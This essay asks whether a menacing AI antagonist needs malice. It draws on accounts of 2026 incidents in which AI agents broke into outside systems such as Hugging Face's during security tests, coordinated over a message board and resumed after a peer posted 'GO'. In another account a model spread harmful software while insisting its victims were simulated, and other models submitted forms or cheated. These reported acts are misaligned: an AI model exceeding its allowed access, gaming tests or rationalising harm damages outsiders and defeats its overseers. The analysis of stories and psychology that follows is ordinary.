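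The nickname fits the agents' escape better than their motive. Skynet attacks people because they are trying to switch it off, whereas the agents described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) were trying to pass a test. The company had set them 898 security puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up. They found ways to leave each other messages, shared what they learned and looked for answers on other companies' computers. Of the puzzles they discussed on their message board during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

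Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They continued the break-in because they had read that the test also checked how a solver reached the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so continuing gained them nothing. They resemble Bostrom's machine that keeps counting its 32 paperclips, except that their unnecessary work involved breaking into somebody else's systems.

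Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents bore ill will towards Hugging Face or its users, but they don't quite fit the strict definition of indifference either. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to a solution. Another stopped because of the harm it might do, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO". Others looked at the message board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

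An agent that gives up a chance of success to avoid harming outsiders gives weight to something besides its task. This reverses the test for malice, which is whether an agent gives up a chance of success to cause harm. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the agent's restraint came from concern for the outsiders or only from respect for rules. The agents that carried on may have given such considerations no weight, or too little to stop them.

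In September 2026 Anthropic described four similar cases, in which its models got into other organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a real company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described everything as a simulation.

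Anthropic at first accepted that explanation, but withdrew it after researchers reran parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the outside world was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, and now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing it and to "biased reasoning", a habit of interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed the model to continue.

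Biased reasoning can make a caring machine act like an indifferent one. Suppose a machine gives people's welfare a weight of 0.2 but estimates only a 1% chance that they are real. Their welfare then has an effective weight of 0.002. A machine biased toward finishing its task can therefore disregard people without changing its principles, by adjusting its view of the facts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos 5 and deliberately connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

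The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, were milder. Models had bypassed restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and submitted forms they should not have. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's name for most of this behaviour, "persistence", meaning working around an obstacle instead of stopping.

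In one case, Anthropic asked a small model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a form suggesting that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If the tip had wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes, the harm would have been purely a side effect, because the model only needed a form to fill in.

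These descriptions come mostly from the companies that built the models, and a company would rather report an overeager machine than a hateful one. However, OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its incident and publish their own report, and Anthropic gave METR wide access to its records.

### Machines that justify themselves

The prediction that a machine would feel no urge to justify itself has not held up well for language models. Bing complained about its treatment, and Betley's model explained why AIs deserved to rule. Yudkowsky had allowed in a footnote that an AI might copy human behaviour from literature, and that exception turned out to matter more than the rule.

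The prediction fits the break-ins better, where the machines did real damage. The agents' messages were to each other, mostly about access, passwords and which agents were getting in the others' way. They made no declarations to Hugging Face about the end of the human era.

Their private reasoning is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2001 argument, which traced honest self-deception to tribal politics. An OpenAI agent that had copied the answer to a programming task wrote a question about whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." Mythos 5 kept producing reasons to think that its victims were imaginary. A model has no tribe, but Mythos 5 still produced convenient beliefs, or at least sentences that stated them.

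The model's biased reasoning may not have been sincere. The model admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which suggests lying more than self-deception. Anthropic also found weak signs that the model's statements did not always match its internal state. The company found no single cause of the biased reasoning in the training, so it is too early to say that the model learned to rationalise from people.

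### Writing hatred, acting on it and feeling it

That language models can write hateful text is beyond doubt. It doesn't follow that they feel hatred or that hatred explains what they do.

There is no good evidence that real AI systems feel hatred. A model trained on human writing would produce convincing complaints whether or not it felt anything, so the complaints can't settle the matter. Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it relied on Mythos 5's statements about its own beliefs. Denials of feelings are equally weak evidence, since companies train their models in how to talk about themselves.

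Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside a version of Claude that they labelled "desperation". It grew stronger under pressure and made the model more likely to cheat or plan blackmail. Something that works like an emotion can therefore influence what a model does, but this doesn't show that the model feels desperate.

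Models' pursuit of a task explains nearly everything they did in the 2026 break-ins, so hatred fails as an explanation there. But task pursuit doesn't explain every case of misconduct. In other experiments, Anthropic found models acting against their instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model, which looks more like loyalty than hatred or indifference.

A hostile persona can also affect what a language model does. When a model works as an agent, the text it produces includes commands that a computer carries out, so whatever leads it to write like a villain can also lead it to act like one. The blackmail tests support this, since the models took actions in a simulated office, and training them on stories about better characters changed what they did.

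If an agent of this kind ran the regional electricity grid and began acting like a machine with a grudge, it might neglect its real work to cut off the directors' suburb first, because a vengeful machine in a story would do that. It would then pass the test for malice, at least while the persona lasted, whether or not it felt anything. But its engineers might be able to end the grudge without making amends, by training the agent on a few hundred harmless examples, as OpenAI's researchers did with their toxic persona.

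## Whether a story needs malice to have menace and conflict

The AI agents in the 2026 break-ins did damage without apparent malice, but the hateful AM and Agent Smith are better roles for an actor. One argument is that this is unavoidable because drama needs malice.

A drama needs conflict, because a character who gets everything he wants has no story. Conflict needs somebody who wants the opposite of what the hero wants. That opponent must target the hero, since otherwise the two might never meet. An indifferent machine targets no human, so it cannot supply a drama's conflict, though it might serve as the background.

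People who study or write stories offer some support for the idea that a story needs malice. Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who broke fairy tales down into a standard series of events, thought that the villain's harmful act gives the tale its movement, in a passage that The Narrative Transformation Lab quotes. In *Screenwriting and the problem of evil*, the screenwriter John August (2010) described his trouble with a script about otherworldly monsters, which he had to write against a backdrop of "indifferent oblivion". In another post, August compared the hero and the antagonist to two people fighting over a steering wheel, and wanted the antagonist to keep making the hero's life harder. Neither a storm nor a machine that has never noticed the hero can do that on purpose.

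### Enemies at cross-purposes

The weak step is the claim that the opposing will must be aimed at the hero, which could mean two things. It could mean that the antagonist must act to stop the hero. An indifferent machine can do this, as the grid computer does when it blacks out a city to keep its engineers from shutting it down, while giving their welfare no weight. The claim could also mean that the antagonist must want the hero to suffer. An indifferent machine never wants that, but many good antagonists don't either.

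Conflict requires incompatible aims, and people can have those while wishing each other well, as when two friends apply for the same job.

In his 1997 guide *Story*, the screenwriting teacher Robert McKee argues that a hero can be only as interesting as the "forces of antagonism" make him. These forces are everything that opposes what the hero wants, including the hero's own nature, other people, institutions and the physical surroundings, and they don't have to include a villain. McKee grants that arch-villains are a delight in some genres, but his example of one is the Terminator, a robot that pursues its target without any sign of malice.

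McKee also describes how the first *Superman* film turns an almost invincible man into an underdog. Lex Luthor launches two nuclear rockets in opposite directions, so Superman has to choose between New Jersey and California. The second rocket sets off an earthquake that kills Lois Lane, and he can bring her back only by breaking his father's rule against interfering with human destiny. Neither choice depends on Luthor's feelings, since a faulty missile computer would have left Superman in the same position. Luthor himself mainly wants to profit from desert land.

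A defender of malice could also cite McKee, who thinks the strongest stories go to the limit of "the dark powers of human nature". For a story about justice, that limit is tyranny, which he illustrates with the film *Missing*. An American searching for his son in Chile discovers that the military junta murdered him, with American complicity, and that no court will act. But McKee considers this worse than an ordinary crime because the generals make and unmake the law as they please. People controlled by an uncaring machine would also have nobody to appeal to.

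August thinks the villain in most films is just "at cross-purposes with the hero" rather than really evil. He ranks the usual motives from least to most evil as self-preservation, propagation, protection of something important, hunger or greed, and revenge. Of these, only revenge requires ill will. He adds bloodlust as a sixth motive, for slasher-film killers such as Jason Voorhees, who kill "just because". August probably overstates his case when he counts Darth Vader as not really evil because Vader doesn't think he is doing wrong, since an avenger can feel entirely in the right and still want someone to suffer.

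His difficulty with oblivion also came less from indifference than from being unable to work out what his monsters wanted. They had more of a mind than zombies but less purpose than Skynet, and the closest comparison he found was how eight-year-old boys must look to the ants they smash. A writer whose antagonist is an optimizer doesn't have this problem, because an optimizer always has a goal, such as more paperclips or less wear on the transformers. But audiences could find paperclips a silly reason for the end of the world.

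### What makes a monster horrifying

In *The Nature of Horror*, the philosopher Noël Carroll (1987) tried to define the emotion that horror stories aim to produce. Carroll says a viewer feels it towards Dracula when the thought of him causes physical agitation, such as a shudder, and the viewer judges him both threatening and impure. Usually the viewer also wants to avoid touching anything like him. A monster that was only threatening would cause fear, and one that was only impure would cause disgust.

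None of these conditions concerns what the monster wants. Carroll takes the idea of impurity from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who found that people tend to regard things as unclean when they cross a culture's basic categories. Ghosts and zombies are both living and dead, and werewolves belong to two species. Carroll lists robots as both animate and inanimate, along with haunted houses that have malevolent wills, so a monster may be malicious but doesn't have to be.

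An indifferent machine could also fail Carroll's test because it isn't disgusting. Nobody would shudder at touching the grid computer's casing, so by his definition it would frighten people without horrifying them, unless the writer gave it a voice or a body that seemed half alive. Bátori, in *Genre Identification and the Case of Horror*, objects that the definition is too narrow because events as well as monsters can be threatening and impure. If that is right, a city freezing in the dark might be horrifying even without a monster. In any case, menace doesn't depend on disgust as horror does.

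### Shortages and deadlines

In Tom Godwin's 1954 story *The Cold Equations*, reprinted in Lightspeed, nobody wants the victim to die. Barton pilots a small emergency ship carrying serum to six men who will die of fever without it. An hour after launch he finds a stowaway, Marilyn Lee Cross, an eighteen-year-old who wants to visit her brother on the planet where the ship is headed. She weighs 110 pounds, and the fuel load the computers calculated is only enough for the ship without her.

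Strange Horizons quotes the passage in which Godwin states the problem as two physical laws. An amount of fuel h will carry a ship of mass m safely to its destination, but the same amount will not carry a ship of mass m plus x, where x is Marilyn's mass. If she stays on board, the ship will run out of fuel before it lands. The crash will kill her and Barton, and the six men will die without the serum. Regulations require the pilot to throw her out at once.

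This is a conflict even by the strict definition, because Barton and the six men can live only if Marilyn doesn't get what she wants. Yet the people in it wish each other well. Barton temporarily reduces the ship's deceleration to save fuel, and the cruiser's computers calculate that she can stay until 19:10, an hour away. She spends the hour writing letters to her family and talking to her brother by radio.

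In a letter that Lightspeed quotes, Godwin's editor, John W. Campbell, wrote that he had sent the story back six times because Godwin couldn't bring himself to let the girl die. Earlier writers had used a similar shortage. Lightspeed mentions a comic about sacrifice, in which a woman who can't land the ship chooses to step out of the airlock, and an E. C. Tubb story about an execution, in which the crew throws out a male stowaway.

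In Stephen Crane's *The Open Boat* (1897), the deadline depends on the characters' strength. Four men from a sunken steamer are trying to reach the Florida coast in a ten-foot dinghy, after two days with hardly any sleep. They can't land because the surf would swamp the boat too far out for them to swim ashore, but the captain realises that if they wait, they will eventually be too weak to swim at all. Crane repeats that the oiler rowed and then the correspondent rowed, so that the reader tires of the rowing too.

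In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells tells readers that an attack is coming while the people in the story are still unaware of it. The Martians have minds "vast and cool and unsympathetic", and their own planet is becoming too cold to live on. Wells also gives them "envious eyes", which sounds more personal, but they envy the Earth because they need it to survive. He asks readers to remember what European settlers did to the Tasmanians before judging the Martians.

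Astronomers see a flash on Mars around midnight for ten nights in a row, and each flash is the launch of a missile. Six years later, the narrator recalls that he was learning to ride a bicycle at the time. When the first missile was less than ten million miles away, he took his wife for a walk under the stars and pointed out Mars. Carroll thinks that the audience's emotions in a horror story should ideally match the characters'. Here the characters are calm, and the scene is menacing because the reader is worried.

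### People who can't agree about the danger

In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, the astronomer Ogilvy finds the first Martian cylinder and assumes there are men inside, "half roasted to death". He runs for help, but a waggoner drives on without listening, and a barman takes him for an escaped lunatic and tries to lock him in the taproom. Wells gets several scenes of frustration and comedy from this before any Martian appears.

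*Jaws* (1975) relies on such arguments for much of its first half. The antagonist is a shark that eats swimmers at a summer resort, and August's only explanation of its motive is that it "is, well, a shark". Brody, the police chief, wants to close the beaches, but the mayor keeps them open because the town depends on summer visitors. The mayor doesn't want anyone to die, but he has convinced himself that the risk is small. In one of the film's most painful confrontations, which doesn't involve the shark directly, the mother of a boy it killed slaps Brody in public because he knew about the danger and let people swim.

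The misunderstanding in Crane's story is simpler. The castaways see a man on the beach waving his coat, then a crowd and a vehicle that they think might be a lifeboat on wheels, but it is an omnibus from a winter resort hotel. They argue over what the waving means and conclude that the people on shore probably think they are fishing. No one on the beach wishes them harm, but they are still at sea when it gets dark.

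A machine could cause the same quarrels. A grid company whose maintenance figures look excellent has as much reason as the mayor to deny that anything is wrong.

### Being hunted

In the second half of *Jaws*, Brody goes out in a boat with a scientist, Hooper, and a shark hunter, Quint, and soon the shark seems to be hunting them. Pursuit helps a writer because the danger keeps getting closer, and each approach can be a scene. Hunger will keep a pursuer going as well as hatred will. The sequel *Jaws: The Revenge* (1987) gave a shark an apparent grudge against Brody's family, and its posters used the tagline "This time it's personal." The grudge didn't obviously make the shark more frightening.

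A shark also approaches Crane's boat at night, when the correspondent believes he is the only man awake. It circles for a while, leaving a glowing trail in the water, and then goes away without attacking. Its presence makes him badly want company.

### The insult of not mattering

The shipwrecked men in Stephen Crane's "The Open Boat" would rather have an enemy. They scold Fate as an incompetent old woman and dare her to drown them after all their work. Crane writes that when a man realises nature doesn't consider him important, he first wants to throw bricks at the temple, and hates that there are no bricks and no temples. Then he wants to meet nature in person so he can kneel and plead. Near the end, the correspondent looks at a windmill on the shore and decides that nature is "flatly indifferent", neither cruel nor kind.

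The ending supports his view. The oiler handles the boat best and swims ahead of the others, but he is the one who drowns. A just sea would have spared him, though a cruel one might have singled him out for his efforts. Crane had survived the real wreck, and an encyclopedia entry on *The Open Boat* names the oiler as Billy Higgins.

The sea doesn't want anything, so strictly speaking the men are not in conflict with it, and the story has plenty of menace but almost no conflict. The claim that drama needs conflict is therefore true only if "conflict" covers every kind of obstacle, as McKee's forces of antagonism do, and conflict in that sense doesn't need an opposing will.

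In a letter of July 5, 1927, reproduced in YogWiki's *Lovecraftian Philosophy*, H. P. Lovecraft wrote that all his tales assumed that human laws, interests and emotions have no significance "in the vast cosmos-at-large". He thought a writer who left the human world behind had to forget that good and evil or love and hate existed. In 1932 he described alien beings that set up outposts on Earth, "occasionally brushing aside" people and other forms of life to make room for themselves.

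Lovecraft doubted that many readers would want this. Farnsworth Wright, the editor of the magazine *Weird Tales*, had rejected "The Call of Cthulhu", and when Lovecraft resubmitted it, he complained in his letter that readers expected a Martian heroine to fall in love with a young man from Earth and make a local prince jealous. The writer Donald Wandrei recalled in a memoir, which Sean Branney and Andrew Leman read from on their podcast *Voluminous*, that Wright had thought readers wouldn't understand the story. Wright accepted it the second time, and it became one of the most famous horror stories in English.

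The success of "The Call of Cthulhu" is weaker evidence than it seems that a story can have menace without malice, because Lovecraft also gave the narrator human enemies. Cthulhu, a gigantic being asleep under the sea, takes no interest in him, but a cult that worships Cthulhu does, and by the end the narrator expects its members to murder him because he knows too much. In a later essay, Lovecraft wrote that a story about other planets needs no villain, and that atmosphere matters more than action. A writer could avoid malice by following this advice strictly, but the story would lack much of what most people call drama.

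Douglas Adams made indifferent destruction comic in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979). A fleet of Vogons, bad-tempered alien bureaucrats, demolishes the Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. When people panic, the Vogon captain tells them that the plans have been on display at Alpha Centauri for fifty years. Earlier that morning, Arthur Dent lies in front of a bulldozer to stop the council from knocking down his house for a road. Prosser, the council's man, tells him that the bulldozer would suffer no damage if it rolled straight over him.

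Prosser considers damage to the bulldozer but not to Arthur, just as an indifferent machine's score omits H. The Vogons are too bad-tempered to be purely indifferent, but they destroy the Earth because it is in the way, not because of their temper, and the people living there don't affect the decision. The demolition takes about two minutes, so Adams's story also has a deadline.

### Who set the fuel limit

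Godwin's story is less convincing than Crane's as a picture of an uncaring universe. Cory Doctorow (2014), in *Cold Equations and Moral Hazard*, argues that Godwin's story passes off human choices as physics. Godwin chose to give the ship little spare fuel and no autopilot able to land it, and within the story the people who run the ships made the same choices. "Moral hazard" is the economists' term for a rule that encourages people to behave badly. Doctorow argues that operators who can blame every emergency on nature never have to explain how they got into it.

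He gets some details wrong. He asks why the explorers had no supply of vaccine, but they had serum until a tornado destroyed it. The ship also carries a small surplus of fuel for bad conditions in the atmosphere.

Other details strengthen his case. Marilyn walked on board when nobody was looking, past a sign telling unauthorized people to keep out, and hid in a closet. The operators already had a regulation about killing stowaways, so they knew people stowed away. Yet apparently nobody had locked the door, looked in the closet or weighed the ship. *On Needless Cruelty in SF* (2019) also criticises the story for negligence.

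One reader commented under Doctorow's column that every author arranges circumstances to suit the plot. That is true, and making things up is a poor reason to criticize Godwin. But he also writes that the law on stowaways was "not of men's choosing", and his own plot gives readers good reason to doubt that claim.

Even if Doctorow is right, the people who wrote the procedures were negligent rather than malicious. They gave too little weight to the life of anyone foolish enough to hide on a ship, but none of them wanted Marilyn dead. His objection does suggest another source of conflict, the question of who is to blame for her death. A second reader proposed a sequel about the inquest.

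### What goes missing without malice

A story with an uncaring antagonist does lose some good scenes. The greatest loss is probably the confrontation, in which the hero faces the enemy and learns why he has suffered. A machine that can talk could give its reasons, but they would be brief and have very little to do with him.

Revenge becomes one-sided when the antagonist is without malice, because it has no wish to avenge anything the hero once did. The hero can still seek revenge, but it makes him look slightly mad. In Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851), the first mate, Starbuck, tells Captain Ahab that it is blasphemous to be enraged with a dumb animal. Quint in *Jaws* has hated sharks since 1945, when he floated among them for days after his ship sank and watched them eat his shipmates. When Brody tries to radio for help, Quint smashes the radio. Ahab and Quint both die, in large part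 because of their own hatred.

Pleading also fails against an indifferent antagonist. Marilyn protests that she hasn't done anything to deserve death, and Barton agrees, but that doesn't change how much fuel the ship has. Bargaining can still work on an antagonist that makes plans, such as the grid computer that would accept power from a dam upriver, but forgiveness has no value to it.

An indifferent machine also cannot have a change of heart. Darth Vader eventually turns on his master to save his son, which is believable because he had some concern for his son all along. A machine that gives zero weight to human welfare has no such concern to rediscover. Somebody might rewrite its goals, but the machine would not have repented. This limits a story less than it might seem to, because many malicious villains never repent either. In another passage from the Narrative Transformation Lab's collection,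 James Jasper and two colleagues even write that villains "cannot be reformed".

The audience may also miss seeing the villain get what he deserves. People cheer when Brody blows up the shark, but a shark isn't guilty of anything, so they are presumably cheering from relief. An uncaring machine does have one advantage, which is that without a grievance it gives the audience little reason to feel sorry for it. According to McKee's website, McKee Story, sympathy for the villain can spoil the excitement of an action film.

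### A storm and a planner

A storm and an indifferent machine both lack malice, but they make very different antagonists, because the machine can anticipate the hero.

Suppose engineers in the blacked-out city need to bring in a generator to send the grid computer its shutdown command. There are two roads, and every night something blocks one of them. If it is snow, which blocks the north road on 70% of nights and the south road on the other 30%, the engineers should always go south, and they will get through 70% of the time.

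Now suppose the computer blocks the engineers instead, by closing the gates of a tunnel on whichever road it expects them to take. If they go south every night, it will close the south road and they will never get through. The best they can do is toss a coin, which gives them an even chance. The computer cares no more about them than the snow does, but they have to guess which road it will close and take the other.

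That comes close to what August wants from an antagonist. The computer makes the engineers' lives harder each time they find a way forward, because their progress threatens its goal. It can also keep them underdogs, which McKee thinks a hero needs to be, by improving its defences as they improve their methods. It can deceive them, for instance by leaving open a road that leads nowhere, and they can try to fool it in return.

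A physical force does not resist in this way. Some of Doctorow's readers suggested that Barton could have thrown out packaging or equipment. If he had found 110 pounds of it in time, the fuel would have lasted and Marilyn would have lived. A ship's computer whose only goal was delivering the serum might have stopped him if losing the equipment made the delivery even slightly less certain, perhaps by locking the storage compartments before he had the idea.

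The computer would leave the engineers alone if they gave up for good, so the writer has to make giving up impossible, for example by leaving four thousand people without heat. This can even improve the plot, because the engineers have to keep making the first move, and August also wants the hero to drive the story rather than just respond to problems.

To close the right tunnel, the computer also has to learn these engineers' habits. People seldom pay that much attention to anyone they don't love or hate, so an audience could easily conclude that the computer hates the engineers.

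## How people respond to harm that nobody intended

An audience that watches the grid computer close one road after another may well decide that the computer hates the engineers, since people have read motives into much simpler things.

### A bully made of cardboard

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and shuts like a door. The large triangle hits the small one repeatedly, chases the disc inside the rectangle, then chases both other shapes around the outside. After they get away, the large triangle breaks down the rectangle's walls.

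The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened in a short film of moving geometric shapes. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman described them in geometric terms, but near the end she called the large triangle "he".

Another 36 women were told to treat the figures as people and say what kind of person each one was. Of these, 35 described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Half of the group thought two men were fighting over a woman. A few thought the other figures had provoked the large triangle, but even they usually called it a bully. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the way it fights, since it keeps hitting the small triangle after the small triangle has stopped moving. A fighter that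 does this seems to gain nothing except the other's pain, which is close to the test for malice.

In his 1983 autobiography, quoted in the British magazine The Psychologist, Heider recalled planning the large triangle as a bully who intrudes on a pair of lovers or friends. The experiment therefore shows that viewers can pick up a motive from movement alone, but not that they will invent a bully for any moving shape. When 44 other women watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a man in trouble and the small one was Evil.

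The grid computer that blocks the engineers' roads moves rather like the large triangle, because it keeps getting in the way of people trying to escape it. The version that cuts the power to spare its transformers never chases anyone, so an audience would have less reason to see it as a bully.

### A supercomputer with a person's limits

A writer could try to prevent the mistake by explaining at the start that the machine is nothing like a person. The experiment with Uncomp, the supercomputer with sensors all over the Earth, suggests that this might not work.

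*Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996) is mainly about God. Of 18 students who filled in a questionnaire, 17 agreed that God can do several mental activities at once, and nobody who answered a question about location thought God is in one place at a time. The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy is drowning with his leg trapped between two rocks. God is answering another prayer elsewhere, but before long pushes one of the rocks aside.

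After each story, the students had about two seconds to say whether it had included a particular statement. Some statements were ordinary facts, such as that the boy was swimming alone. Others added a human limit that the story had not mentioned, such as that God finished answering the other prayer before helping the boy. The students answered correctly for 86.2% of the ordinary facts but only 38.8% of the human limits.

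Fifteen other students heard the same stories with a computer, Uncomp, in God's place. They first heard a description of Uncomp twice and took a quiz on it, and only one made a mistake. They then got 81.5% of the ordinary facts right but rejected only 49.1% of the human limits. Some remembered the stories as saying that Uncomp had moved, although they had just learned that it couldn't.

Yudkowsky cited the result as a warning about how people imagine AI, but it came from only 15 students. Barrett and Keil also thought that Uncomp might have been too new and complicated an idea to use while following a story. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, adds that some of the limits Barrett and Keil tested, such as being in one place, apply to ordinary objects as much as to people.

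The description also said that the United Nations had built Uncomp to do good in the world and had given it programs for ethics and emotions. Uncomp therefore wasn't an indifferent machine, and the students had no chance to attribute hatred to a machine without feelings.

Yudkowsky's draft also discusses the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. He suspected that the artists never asked what a giant insect would find attractive, and treated their own attraction to the woman as a fact about her that any creature would notice. People who care about a film's hero may similarly assume that he matters to the machine, and hatred would then explain why it keeps trying to kill him.

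### The same loss, with and without a culprit

People tend to think a harm is greater when they believe somebody meant to cause it. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske showed this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose. The employees lost the same amount either way, but people who thought he had meant it rated the harm 39% higher.

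*Intent to Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an executive who deliberately lost money so that his employees would work harder for future profits. He did not hate anyone. The harm was instrumental, because he used his employees' loss to get more work out of them. Harm can therefore look worse because it was deliberate, even without malice, and the same may be true of a machine that kills people for their atoms.

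In another experiment, 55 people read about a town that had run short of water. They briefly saw a list of the resulting losses and estimated the total, which was $2,862. Those who read about an unintended shortage guessed $2,753 on average, about 4% too low. Those who read that a man had deliberately diverted the river guessed $5,120, or 79% too high. The exaggeration persisted when people could earn money by being accurate, and also when they could enter a separate sum as punishment.

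Accounts differ on what caused the unintended shortage. Scientific American describes it as an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science and a psychology blog post, *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), describe it as a drought. If it was a drought, only one group had a person to blame, so the difference between the groups might not be due to intention alone. The experiment with the chief executive isolates intention better because the same man makes the same investment in both versions.

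Ames and Fiske think that people who want to punish someone exaggerate the damage to build a case against them. In their analysis, the wish to blame accounted for the whole effect. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they later adapted methods from animal research to measure that wish more directly.

*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* found that judges and attorneys, like people without legal training, rated deliberate harms as more severe than equivalent accidents. The judges and attorneys rated the accidents as less severe than people without legal training did, but were no more lenient about deliberate harm. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, people rated someone who deliberately attacked an object as meaner than someone who hurt a person by accident (42 against 26), and wanted the attack on the object punished more harshly.

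People also judge harm that is only a by-product more leniently than harm that someone does directly. Ziano, Wang and colleagues found this in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, where they repeated an older experiment, this time with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.7 in the original. An audience might therefore judge a machine that uses people as material more harshly than one whose factories overheat the air, although neither gives any weight to people.

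Harm can also make people think the victim is more aware. Scientific American describes experiments in which people read about a nurse who either mistreated or cared for a patient in a vegetative state. Those who read about mistreatment thought the patient was more aware, and the same happened when the patient was a robot. This could help a writer whose machine has a grievance, because an audience that sees a grid company wipe its computer's memory every night may be readier to believe that the computer has a mind.

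### Gilbert's missing moustache

Ames and Fiske suggested that their results might help explain why governments put so much more effort into preventing terrorism than into preventing global warming. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had already offered a broader explanation in a 2006 Los Angeles Times essay, *If only gay sex caused global warming*, which he reprinted on his blog in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*.

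Gilbert argues that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden. He says terrorism has all four features and global warming has none. He writes that "global warming lacks a mustache", meaning that there is no enemy behind it. He points out that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which kills between 250,000 and 500,000. He also suspects that few people would be able to name the date if lightning had made two planes crash into a New York skyscraper.

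The essay doesn't mention AI, but within three days it was circulating on a mailing list about threats to humanity's survival. If Gilbert is right, people who worry about indifferent machines will have trouble getting others to worry too, because a paperclip maximizer doesn't intend harm either.

The experiments support only part of Gilbert's argument. Ames and Fiske found that intention makes a loss look larger, but people who read about the unintended water shortage estimated the damage almost exactly. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* observes that people exaggerated the deliberate harm but did not underestimate the unintended harm. They were also judging damage that had already happened and that the experimenters had asked them to think about, whereas Gilbert's claim is about whether people notice a danger in time.

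A comparison between terrorism and global warming also cannot show how much intention matters, because by Gilbert's own account the two differ in all four ways. People can be badly frightened by something that has no intentions. In early 2020, a virus led millions to stay at home. Many people can also name the year the *Titanic* sank, although nobody intended its collision with the iceberg. Both threats were sudden and immediate, so they fit the rest of Gilbert's theory quite well. They suggest that a threat can provoke a strong response without being intentional if it has enough of the other features.

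A film can easily supply at least two of these. The grid computer cuts off the heating one night in January, and people are in danger within hours. A machine that bought up farmland over fifty years would be much harder to make alarming. The remaining one is moral outrage, which people can feel toward somebody who simply doesn't care as well as toward a wicked enemy.

### The chairman who doesn't care

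Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The others read a version in which the programme will help the environment. The chairman cares just as little about helping it, and the environment benefits.

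Knobe then asked whether the chairman had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. He repeated the experiment on 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill and sends a squad to the top. In one version, the order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire and some of them die, while in the other it takes them out of danger.

| Story | Side effect | People who called it intentional |
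|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Harms the environment | 82% |
| Chairman | Helps the environment | 23% |
| Lieutenant | Puts soldiers in the line of fire | 77% |
| Lieutenant | Takes soldiers out of the line of fire | 30% |

The chairman is close to an indifferent optimizer. He gives the environment zero weight and considers only profit, so he would approve the programme whatever its environmental effects. He does not meet the test for malice, since nothing suggests that he would give up a dollar to do damage. His motive is the same in both versions, yet most people thought he brought about the bad result intentionally but not the good one.

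Knobe thinks blame may explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. People might judge an indifferent machine the same way. If it caused a disease as a side effect of making paperclips, most people would probably say it had done so on purpose, but few would thank it for curing one in the same way.

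The effect held up when Richard Klein and colleagues repeated Knobe's experiment in 2018 as part of a large international project, and the difference was even bigger. Researchers still disagree about what it means. Some think people call the harm intentional because the chairman ignored a rule that should have stopped him. Others think people call it intentional because saying "not intentionally" would sound like excusing him. People can do harm intentionally without hatred, and Knobe didn't ask whether the chairman disliked the environment. His results suggest that an audience will hold an indifferent character responsible, but not that it will see him as malicious.

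The chairman and the lieutenant are also human. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave a similar role to an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Many participants were willing to call the system reckless and to blame it, particularly when the story described it as more sophisticated. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer compared a human, a company and a robot that each knowingly risked serious harm. Participants blamed the three to a fairly similar degree and attributed fairly similar states of mind to them.

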